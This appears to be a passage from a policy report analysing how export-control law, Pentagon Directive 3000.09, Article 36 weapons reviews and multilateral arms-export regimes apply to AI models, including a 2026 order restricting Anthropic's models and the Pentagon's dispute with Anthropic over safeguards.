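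But distillation takes many queries, so this argument supports limits on bulk use better than a ban on every foreign user. The argument also depends on what a customer might do later, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release. Anthropic could look for accounts that behave like a distillation campaign without checking each user's nationality.

Rozenshtein suggests avoiding the problem of release by treating each answer as technology. The law defines technology to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item. If Fable told a foreign user how to build a listed intrusion tool, the answer might be controlled, and Anthropic would clearly have released it.

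This is the government's most promising theory, but it does not match the letter. Lutnick put the licence requirement on the two models and did not name any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. Mayer Brown adds that the regulations use the stricter word "required" where the statute has "necessary". Most answers have nothing to do with weapons or hacking, so to ban all of them the government would also have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not separate out the dangerous ones. The 2017 changes are another difficulty, since they exempt technology that people exchange to disclose or fix vulnerabilities, and Fable's work in Amazon's report was largely of that kind.

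BIS's past position on remote access may be the biggest obstacle. In 2009 the bureau advised that supplying computing power over the internet is not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, it took a similar view of software that a company hosts in the United States, as long as foreign users can't download it or receive its code. Cloud companies built their businesses on this advice, which was still on BIS's website in June.

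Congress seems to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over foreign remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS did not yet have that power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency may already have. BIS could also change its 2009 advice, which it wrote with rented processors and ordinary software in mind, neither of which could write an attack program on request.

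Anthropic had a possible defence of its own, the exemption for published software, which Harvard Law Review calls plausible. But this defence looks weak because Anthropic had opened a service to the public without ever publishing the model.

The government had a respectable case for controlling access to the weights but a poor one for controlling ordinary use. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, found at least a plausible legal framework. After it was published, Harvard Law Review called the legal backing "novel and uncertain". It is not clear that other statutes would have worked better. The emergency powers behind American sanctions already cover some cloud services for Russia, but they exempt "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers.

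### The lawsuit, the hearing and the November rule

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. The company said it had built its platform around Fable and had a contractual right to use it, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the export control statute and that Fable's answers were protected informational materials.

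The government withdrew the order a week later, which probably made most of the case moot, since courts do not usually strike down a rule that no longer applies. A short, private order is therefore hard to test in court if the government can withdraw it before a judge rules. Such orders are also hard to challenge because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of the department's decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review. A challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution.

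Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call. No other department had formally reviewed the order, and Kessler said that "is informed" letters do not require such a review. Asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, he said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

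On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the executive order of 2 June, which expressly disclaims any licensing requirement, has become voluntary in name only. The think tank is a persistent critic of the administration, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with public disclosure and access to the courts, and regards the proposed FRONTIER Act and AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at such a law.

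The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed remote access again in November 2026, this time with a published rule. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will supply a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equal to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A data centre that already has the chips also needs a licence if it later starts serving such customers above the threshold. BIS made an exception for systems that recommend products or posts.

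The November rule is much easier to defend than the June letter because it sets a numerical threshold, names the countries it targets, and is open to public comment. BIS also attached the requirement to the chips, which are physical goods on an existing list, rather than declaring remote use itself an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the bureau's old position without overturning it. The rule also deleted the unused entry for model weights. As a result, the United States now has a published control on the computing power that Chinese companies rent, but none on the weights of American models or their outputs.

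### Where a line could fall on a network

In the June order, Lutnick controlled who could use the models, regardless of what users had connected them to. Canadians could no longer use Fable, whether they wanted help with a poem or had given it free access to a company's servers.

A rule that took effect only when someone connected to another computer would have applied much later. Amazon's researchers obtained a list of flaws and a short program, and there would have been no connection until someone ran the program against another person's computer. With a robot arm, the state can inspect the machine that stands between the model's output and an injury. On a network, harm may follow the output in less than a second, and the equipment is an ordinary laptop.

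Regulators have one advantage on networks that they lack with machinery. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can cut off every user at once, as Anthropic did in an evening. No car regulator could stop hundreds of millions of vehicles that quickly. But this power ends when somebody publishes the model's weights, and it is of little use if foreign models are as good.

| Point of control | Who must comply | What it misses |
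|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | The developer and anyone who holds a copy | Customers who use the model without a copy |
| Using the model online | The company that runs it | Downloaded models and foreign services |
| Letting an agent run code | The user, or the maker of the agent software | A person who runs the model's code by hand |
| Entering a computer without its owner's consent | Whoever attacks | Attackers whom no court can reach |

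Laws against hacking already use the last of these tests, whether the owner authorised the access, and it describes the harm best. It is hard to apply before an attack. BIS's 2021 licence exception tries to do so by making exporters consider whether their customers will have the owner's authorisation. A company that runs a model could have a similar duty, but it usually sees only the request, and as Moussouris pointed out, defenders ask the same questions as attackers.

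For some tasks, the company could ask for proof that the customer controls the system to be tested. Many commercial security scanners will test a website only after the customer has placed a particular file or code on it. A law could require the same check before an agent probes a live system for weaknesses. This would not work for a model that examines source code, because anybody can hold a copy of an open-source program, and a flaw in that copy exists on every computer that runs the program.

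## When an AI system counts as a weapon

The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models relied on export rules for dual-use items. Weapons are subject to stricter laws, but these use different tests, so an AI system can count as a weapon under one law and not under another. The test in US arms-export law is mostly what developers designed an item for. The test in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, is whether a person or the weapon selects the target. A 1977 treaty also requires most countries to review each new weapon in light of its expected use and effects.

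Suppose a company develops a video tracker for wildlife cameras. An army later installs it in an unarmed surveillance drone, and then in a loitering munition, a small drone that circles over an area until it crashes into a target. The tracker's legal status differs across the three products, even if the tracker itself is identical.

### The Munitions List and "specially designed"

The State Department licenses arms exports under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. Its rules cover everything on the US Munitions List, which has 21 categories. Most exports of listed items need a licence even when the buyer is an ally.

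Some entries simply name a product, such as armed drones. Others cover parts that are "specially designed" for a listed product, and since 2013 the rules have defined that phrase in two steps. The first step catches any part or software "for use in or with a defense article". The second releases much of what the first caught. In particular, software is not specially designed if any of these is true:

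- It has the same function and performance as software already in production for an unlisted product.
- Its developers knew from the start that it would serve both listed and unlisted products.
- They developed it for general use, with no particular product in mind.

A company can rely on either of the last two only if it has records from the time of development, so whether it makes a military item can depend on its own paperwork.

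The tracker in the wildlife camera is plainly not for use in a weapon. (A thermal camera might still need a Commerce Department licence because of its sensor.) An exact copy in the surveillance drone should also avoid military controls, even though the military drone itself is on the list. But if engineers retrain the tracker to recognise tanks from the air, it no longer does the same job, and the State or Commerce Department would probably control it as a military item. An unmodified tracker in the munition might also avoid military controls, but the guidance unit around it probably would not, because the list covers guidance systems specially designed for missiles.

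The Munitions List also controls technical data, the information needed to design, build, operate or repair a listed weapon. Technical data includes software "directly related" to the weapon. That phrase is vaguer than "specially designed", so it is less certain whether the list covers a piece of software than whether it covers a lens or a fin. General principles taught in universities and information in the public domain are exempt. The exemption for fundamental research is narrower than the Commerce Department's because it covers accredited American universities but not companies.

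Americans also need the State Department's permission to provide a "defense service", which includes helping a foreigner design or modify a listed weapon. An American engineer who helps a foreign manufacturer fit the tracker to a munition may therefore need approval even if anyone can download the tracker. This is the closest the arms-export rules come to controlling the act of connecting an AI system to a weapon.

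Listed parts generally stay under export control when built into civilian products. Suppose a company trains the tracker from its wildlife cameras to follow tanks, and the retrained tracker is a listed part. If the company then put that tracker back into the cameras, it could need an arms licence to export them. Software can therefore move from civilian products into weapons much more easily than it can move back.

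### Directive 3000.09 and the choice of target

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) governs the American military's weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that chooses and attacks targets by itself once activated. This includes operator-supervised systems, which let a person stop an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

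A semi-autonomous weapon may still find, track and rank possible targets by itself, time the shot, and steer itself to the target. The SMASH rifle sight would normally fall in this class, because the shooter picks the target and the computer only times the shot.

The munition could fall in either class. If a soldier taps one tank on a screen and the tracker follows it, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the soldier types "tank" and sends the munition to search a valley, it is autonomous, because under the directive a type of target, "such as a particular model of tank", is not a specific group. If the tracker accepts both kinds of instruction, the directive treats the munition as autonomous.

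Even a specific group of targets can be hard to define. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one, or whether doing so would make the swarm autonomous.

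An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials at two points. Before formal development, these are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that:

- the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force";
- the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions;
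- the design and the plan for its use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets; and
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

For the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. The officials need test results instead of plans, and the results must include a demonstration that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it doesn't behave as intended. A later change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review if it is substantial enough to fall outside the original approval.

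The directive places few limits on early research. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, told Breaking Defense that the first review comes when a weapons programme is about to leave the science and technology stage. A military laboratory can therefore build and test an experimental tracker without senior approval.

Several classes of weapon do not need the senior review, although they still need testing and a legal review:

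- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or mass attacks, as long as they target objects such as missiles and not people.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against similar objects.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as by jamming a drone's radio.

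The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive excludes some technology, including cyber capabilities, mines and unarmed platforms. The surveillance drone is therefore exempt, even if its tracker picks out a truck that an artillery crew then shells. The exclusion makes sense for a drone that maps roads, but much less for one whose mistakes could lead soldiers to attack the wrong target.

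The directive binds only the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to law enforcement and border control.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that US policy prohibits neither developing nor using autonomous weapons. People often misread the directive as a ban, and according to a former official writing in War on the Rocks, many people inside the Pentagon misread the original 2012 version this way. "Human judgment" can mean a commander's decision about where, when and why to use the weapon; it does not mean manual control. The US government has deliberately left "appropriate" flexible.

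In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. But before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the policy.

Outsiders can't judge how strict the senior review is in practice. The Pentagon declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) whether any particular weapon had gone through it. Congress has since required annual reports on approvals and deployments until 2029, and notice of any waiver, so its defence committees should know more than the public.

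### Article 36 and expected use

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, has more than 170 parties. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 separately requires legal reviews that cover the law of war.

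Reviewers usually check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target. They consider its normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. They also need to know how well it works, since a weapon that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians may be lawful in some places but not others.

Suppose tests show that the tracker mistakes one farm tractor in twenty for an armoured vehicle. That error may hardly matter in an empty desert, but it could make the munition unlawful to use in farmland at harvest time. A reviewer could approve the munition only for use in empty desert. If engineers then retrained the tracker, its error rate might change, and the earlier tests would no longer be good evidence for the approval.

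Article 36 covers the munition whether the soldier selects a particular tank or tells it to attack any tank. The duty to review a new weapon begins when a state starts studying it, which is earlier than the Pentagon's senior review. The surveillance drone is harder to classify. It is not a weapon, but there is a good argument that it is a "means of warfare" if its output determines where shells land. Lawyers disagree about how closely a supporting system must be tied to an attack for Article 36 to apply. Ordinary products can also trigger the duty, for example if an army buys wildlife cameras to set off explosives.

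The main weakness is enforcement. Each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and only a minority of the parties are known to have a regular procedure.

### One tracker under all three tests

| Product | Arms-export law | Directive 3000.09 | Article 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife camera | Not on the Munitions List | Not a weapon system | No review |
| Surveillance drone, original tracker | Drone listed, tracker probably not | Exempt because unarmed | Disputed if it guides attacks |
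| Surveillance drone, tracker retrained on tanks | Drone listed, tracker probably controlled | Exempt because unarmed | Disputed if it guides attacks |
| Munition, soldier selects one tank | Munition and guidance unit listed | Semi-autonomous, so no senior review | Review |
| Munition, told to find any tank | Munition and guidance unit listed | Autonomous, so senior review at two points | Review, perhaps with limits on where to use it |

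The three tests clearly agree only about the wildlife camera. Retraining the drone's tracker probably changes its export status but makes no difference under the directive. For the munition, typing "tank" instead of tapping on a tank leads to a senior review under the directive but has no effect on the export licence.

Much of this disagreement is reasonable. Export officials have little reason to care whether a soldier approves each of a tank tracker's targets, because a foreign army could benefit from the tracker either way. But if a legislator wrote "weapon" into an AI law without choosing a test, it would be unclear whether the surveillance drone counted as one. The drone is probably the most important case, because an army can use a single drone to find targets for many weapons.

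The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes or uses them, so it doesn't need to define which systems count as weapons. Defence is mainly a matter for the member states, all of which are parties to Additional Protocol I. Because the exclusion depends on use, the Act could apply to a military surveillance drone if an army lent it to the police, even with the same software.

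### A definition based on behaviour

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, propose a different test. The group, mostly researchers at Harvard with one from the US Army War College, considers labels such as "fully autonomous" too vague. They would require extra oversight for a military system that meets both of these criteria:

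1. It needs machine learning to function, and this creates risks specific to AI, such as misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably or performing badly in unfamiliar surroundings.
2. Machine learning contributes to decisions or advice about using lethal force, with some autonomy, whether or not a person oversees it.

This line excludes some systems that the Pentagon's includes, and adds others. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the 1980s that homes in on radar signals, can select its own targets, but it would not need the extra oversight because it behaves predictably and uses no modern AI. Of the earlier examples, the surveillance drone would need the oversight if its tracker recommended targets, and the munition would need it in either mode.

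Simmons-Edler and colleagues think precise rules of this kind would protect civilian research. Civilian AI is unusually easy for armies to repurpose, so officials who are unsure which advances matter for war may restrict too much, for example by limiting what researchers publish or where they travel. A clear definition of the dangerous systems would give officials less reason to overrestrict. The group also wants international law to specify when data centres, models and researchers that serve both civilians and armies become lawful military targets, because a civilian object can lose its protection if it contributes effectively to military action.

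The argument is plausible but incomplete. Governments restrict research partly to keep it from rivals, and better safety rules for a country's own weapons would not remove that motive.

The criteria may also be too broad to keep civilian AI out of weapons regulation, as they are meant to. Advice is enough to meet the second criterion, so they cover language models that summarise reports and suggest targets for commanders. The group's list of existing systems includes Defense Llama, a military version of Meta's general-purpose model. The criteria could therefore cover the most widely used civilian models as soon as an army adopted them. A defender could reply that only the military version would face extra oversight, and that bad advice can kill people just as a bad guidance system can. That reply is fair, but the developer of the original model might still face demands for information and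 testing.

Tan's article suggests another objection to relying on technical behaviour. The same attack drone can count as autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on the doctrine for its use, so engineers who examine only the machine may miss what makes it dangerous. The criteria of Simmons-Edler and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they apply in both modes, but they also treat a drone that follows one chosen tank much like one that searches for any tank.

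Their criticism of Directive 3000.09 is more convincing. The directive requires a new review after a substantial change, but it gives little guidance on how much retraining counts as substantial or how often to re-examine a model that keeps learning. Car manufacturers in Europe face the same problem with software updates, but they can usually collect far more evidence from daily use than an army can in peacetime.

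### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions", including labelling the company a supply-chain risk.

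The dispute was about who should set the limits on use. "Any lawful use" is a broader condition than it sounds, because American law has no general ban on autonomous weapons and the main restrictions are in a directive that the Pentagon wrote and can rewrite. Anthropic's terms were therefore stricter than the law on this point. The developer may also know better than the buyer how its model fails.

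The Pentagon's best argument is that elected officials and military commanders should decide how the country fights, because they answer to the public and private companies do not. If a company can switch off a model during an operation, soldiers may lose a tool they depend on. But this argument is stronger against a remote off switch than against a company's refusal in advance to sell a product for a particular use.

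The terms of the dispute were also unclear. Directive 3000.09 has no separate category for "fully autonomous" weapons, and its definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons that a person supervises. A company that refuses to support "fully autonomous weapons" may or may not be refusing to help with a supervised gun that shoots down missiles.

Neither the directive nor Anthropic's refusal clearly covers a model that only recommends targets. According to NOTUS, Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American operation against Iran. Military use of AI came under scrutiny after US forces mistakenly struck an Iranian girls' school, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military facility. The reported error was in the data, not the model, but a person who approves hundreds of targets a day has little time to notice either kind.

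### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. The memorandum also largely settled the contract dispute in the Pentagon's favour. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

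The memorandum prohibits surveillance only when it is "unauthorized or unlawful." Anthropic had wanted to rule out domestic mass surveillance even where the law might allow it.

The new directive was due by 3 September. The Pentagon had not published one by early December, so the 2023 text was still the latest public version. The defence secretary must notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, but that rule does not require public notice.

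Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the rewrite because he trusted the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. His argument is more reassuring about weapons that miss their targets or attack their own side, which commanders have every reason to avoid, than about weapons that work well but endanger civilians. Horowitz still thought Congress should write the central role of human judgment into law.

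### The Senate's draft rules

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027 on 10 June. According to Liang, the draft would make the directive's review process law and require that people be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it and take manual control. It would also require records of how the weapon selected its targets, and a central register of failures and near misses. It would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

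The committee mostly followed the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill would forbid autonomous weapons from using lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". Oddly, it tries to define those levels by how dangerous the weapon is rather than by what a person has to decide. Level 1 means that a failure would pose little or no risk to human life, and Level 2 means that the risk would be moderate or high.

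The bill is stricter than the directive in some ways. It would cover AI capabilities as well as autonomous weapons, and each approval would expire after three years, which would help with models that change over time. But an under secretary would verify each system, consulting the vice chairman before fielding, whereas the directive requires three officials to agree.

The bill's exceptions are also wider than the directive's. Under the directive, a supervised gun that defends a ship skips the senior review but must still allow appropriate human judgment. The bill would exempt such weapons from its general policy, its requirements on human judgment and its reviews. The defence secretary could also exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors, after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. A congressional defence committee could block that exemption by objecting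 within 30 days. The exemption is sensible if machines make fewer mistakes, but the department that wants the weapon would be judging the evidence.

The bill's list of exceptions also includes the unarmed surveillance drone, so the bill would probably not change the status of the tracker's most doubtful case. Enforcement is also a concern because the draft relies on the Pentagon's testing office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, and Liang notes that the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

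The House committee's version was shorter and gave the Pentagon more discretion. It required the department to update its policy on autonomous systems, taking into account many of the same issues. Congress had not enacted either version by early December. The House and Senate each released a new text on 8 December, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two texts still differed.

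The Pentagon is preparing to use many more of these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November sets October 2027 as the target for the new command to begin operating. The command needs authorisation from Congress, but the memo says the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation does not come.

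## How supplier states limit the spread of conventional weapons

The US Munitions List and similar lists in other countries specify which weapons a company needs permission to export. Officials then decide, sale by sale, who may buy them. One government's refusal achieves little if the buyer can get the same weapon elsewhere, so since 1949 groups of supplier states have tried to coordinate what they refuse to sell.

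### An export licence, step by step

Suppose a Czech company wants to sell 200 rifles with target-tracking sights to the army of a country that borders a civil war. Procedures differ between exporting countries, but they run roughly like this:

1. The company classifies the goods by comparing the rifles and sights with the entries on its national control list. If it can't tell whether an entry applies, it asks the licensing authority.
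2. Officials consider the destination. An arms embargo normally ends the matter. Otherwise they ask whether the country is at war, how its forces treat civilians, and how often weapons leak across its borders.
3. They look into the end user, along with the brokers, banks and freight companies involved. An order from a defence ministry is less suspicious than the same order from a trading company that opened last month.
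4. The buyer signs an end-use certificate. It names the goods, the quantity and the final user, and usually promises that the buyer will not pass the weapons on without the exporting government's consent.
5. The authority approves the sale, refuses it or adds conditions, such as delivery in batches to a named depot. Customs officers can then compare the shipment with the licence.
6. After delivery, the exporting government may ask for proof of arrival or send somebody to count the rifles.

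An end-user certificate is only as reliable as the person who signs it. In 1999 Ukraine allowed the export of 68 tonnes of weapons based on a certificate from Burkina Faso. A plane owned by the arms dealer Leonid Minin then carried much of the cargo on to Liberia, which was under a United Nations embargo.

Checks after delivery can catch this kind of fraud, but governments make few of them compared with the number of licences they issue. EU member states issued more than 31,000 arms export licences in 2024, worth nearly €316 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU arms export rules face scrutiny as global conflicts sustain illicit trade* (2026). Following every shipment to its depot would take a very large number of inspectors, so governments put most of their effort into deciding whether to grant a licence.

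A supplier can also keep some influence after a sale. A 2018 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that the United States can cut off replacement parts and ammunition if a customer misuses its weapons. This is a serious threat to an air force whose drones need new engines, but much less of one to a militia with rifles, which can keep working for decades.

### Goods that are on no list

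No list can name every item useful in a weapon, so most supplier states add end-use controls, which require a licence based on an item's intended use or recipient. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) describes a version for missiles, in which an exporter needs authorisation for an unlisted item once a government has told the exporter that it may be intended for a system that delivers nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. EU and US rules can also apply when the exporter already knows of a forbidden use, and they cover some conventional military uses in embargoed countries.

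A company that makes small petrol engines for powered paragliders can normally ship them abroad without a licence. If officials tell it that a customer is fitting the engines to attack drones for an embargoed army, it needs a licence for its next shipment to that customer, even though the engines are the same.

End-use controls are the arms trade rules most similar to the proposal to regulate AI by its use. Both have the same weakness, because they depend on someone finding out about the use. An honest seller has little reason to suspect a middleman who orders ten engines at a time, supposedly for crop sprayers. The controls therefore work best when an intelligence service already knows the buyer, or when the order is so odd that the seller asks questions.

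### COCOM and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Western governments set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) in 1949 to keep arms and advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. COCOM had no founding treaty. By the end, its 17 members were the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They agreed on common lists of restricted items, and a member that wanted to sell a listed item to the bloc generally needed the consent of all the others.

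COCOM had no inspectors, so it depended on each member to check its own companies. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. The Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg supplied the computers that controlled the machines. The companies got licences by describing the equipment as simpler than it was. American officials blamed the sale for making Soviet submarines harder to find, although the Soviet navy had started making them quieter before the sale.

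After the Cold War, COCOM's members no longer agreed on whom to keep technology from. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, they began negotiating a successor in November 1993 and wanted to remove obstacles to Russia's access to high technology. COCOM closed in March 1994, but its members kept their controls until the Wassenaar Arrangement began work in 1996, with Russia as a member.

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a separate agreement, dates from 1987, when the United States and six other countries founded it.

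| Agreement | Members | Decisions | Legal force | Can one member block another's sale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCOM (1949–1994) | 17 at the end | Unanimous | Informal | Yes, for many listed sales to the Soviet bloc |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) | 35 | Consensus | Political commitment | No |
| Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) | 42 | Consensus | Political commitment | No |

The biggest change was that members could no longer veto each other's individual sales. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exchange information about arms deliveries and some refusals, but each decides on its own exports, and one may sell what another has refused. The arrangement also does not target any particular country.

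The Wassenaar Arrangement's lists still matter because governments copy them into binding law. A growing number of non-members do so too, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Adoption can be slow, even among members. The United States took almost eight years to add the 2013 entries on intrusion software to its own regulations.

### Russia's veto since 2022

Russia and Ukraine both belong to Wassenaar. After its full-scale invasion in 2022, Russia could still block changes to a list that Ukraine's suppliers rely on. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta, who study export controls at SIPRI, wrote in June 2026 that Russia had been vetoing new entries to the control lists of Wassenaar, the missile regime and the equivalent group for nuclear exports. Wassenaar has failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022.

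Russia has also kept out new members. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025) cites a Montenegrin government document saying that Montenegro had met every condition for joining and that Russia was blocking its entry.

The Wassenaar Arrangement still partly works. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members updated the lists that year. Members could also discuss proposals that Russia would not accept, and some members then adopted them nationally. Bromley and Maletta give quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) as examples. In September 2026 the European Commission added semiconductor equipment and advanced computing circuits to the EU's list of dual-use items. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with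 military potential* (2026) reports that the update combined the decisions of three supplier groups with extra commitments that EU members had accepted within Wassenaar.

Despite the veto, members can still restrict trade with Russia by imposing their own sanctions, but they lose a single list that everyone applies. If 30 countries control a machine tool and 12 do not, a buyer can look for a seller among the 12. Exporters also face slightly different rules in each country.

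American and allied officials have discussed excluding Russia from the Wassenaar Arrangement or continuing without it, which WorldECR (2024) calls "Wassenaar minus one". Bromley and Maletta observe that such proposals have gained little support. A smaller group could agree more quickly, but the United States has become less involved. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings. China applied to join in the 2000s, but members had doubts about its export record and the application stalled.

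### The Arms Trade Treaty

The agreements above are non-binding arrangements among supplier states. In 2013 the UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty, which is legally binding and open to every state. It took effect in December 2014 and covers eight categories of conventional weapons, from battle tanks to small arms, along with ammunition and parts. It does not cover dual-use items in general, and it has no category for software.

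Article 6 forbids some exports outright. A state may not approve a sale that would break a UN Security Council embargo or the state's other relevant treaty obligations. It also may not approve a sale if it knows at the time that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, such as deliberate attacks on civilians.

If Article 6 does not forbid the sale, Article 7 requires officials to assess its risks. They must consider whether the weapons would help or harm peace and security, and whether someone could use them to commit or facilitate terrorism, organised crime, or serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law. They must also consider measures that could lower the risk, and refuse the sale if an "overriding risk" remains.

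If Czech officials know that the army intends to use the 200 rifles in a massacre, Article 6 prohibits the sale. If they know only that one of the army's brigades has a record of abuses, Article 7 applies. They might then consider sending the rifles to another unit and requiring inspections, but they would have to judge whether a commander could move the rifles afterwards.

The treaty does not define "overriding". Some governments take it to mean "clear" or "substantial", while others could argue that a sale's contribution to security outweighs the danger. No international body reviews their decisions, so disputes end up in national courts, if anywhere. In February 2024 a Dutch appeals court ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 fighter parts to Israel because of a clear risk of serious violations of humanitarian law. The Dutch Supreme Court later told the government to reassess the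 licence itself. In June 2025 the High Court in London rejected a challenge to British exports of F-35 parts.

By August 2026 the Arms Trade Treaty had 118 parties. China joined in 2020, but Russia never signed, and the United States signed without ratifying. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* finds that membership is still growing slowly, that key suppliers and recipients remain outside the treaty, and that many reports are missing. The missing reports make the treaty hard to evaluate, because researchers cannot compare what states promised with what they shipped unless the states publish the figures.

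### The missile regime's threshold

The Missile Technology Control Regime divides the items it controls into two categories. Category I includes complete rockets and uncrewed aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Members should have "a strong presumption to deny" these exports whatever their purpose, and may approve them only on "rare occasions". Members may not export factories for making Category I items. They have much more discretion over Category II, which covers less sensitive items, including other complete uncrewed aircraft that can fly at least 300 km, whatever their payload.

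The founders of the Missile Technology Control Regime set its thresholds with nuclear weapons in mind. They took 500 kg as roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead and 300 km as the distance a missile would need to cover in a regional conflict. The same rule covered drones because people in 1987 expected that they would also be used to deliver such weapons, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Uncrewed military systems*.

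A seller cannot avoid Category I just by advertising a smaller payload, because the regime accounts for the trade-off between payload and range. Iraq used that trade-off in the 1980s when it modified Soviet Scud missiles, which carried about a tonne for 300 km, to fly roughly twice as far with a much lighter warhead.

The calculation for a drone is simple if its fuel consumption stays constant. Suppose an aircraft can lift 900 kg of fuel and payload together and burns 0.2 kg of fuel per kilometre. The brochure gives a payload of 200 kg, which leaves 700 kg for fuel and a range of 3,500 km. With a payload of 500 kg, there would be 400 kg left for fuel:

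400 kg ÷ 0.2 kg per km = 2,000 km

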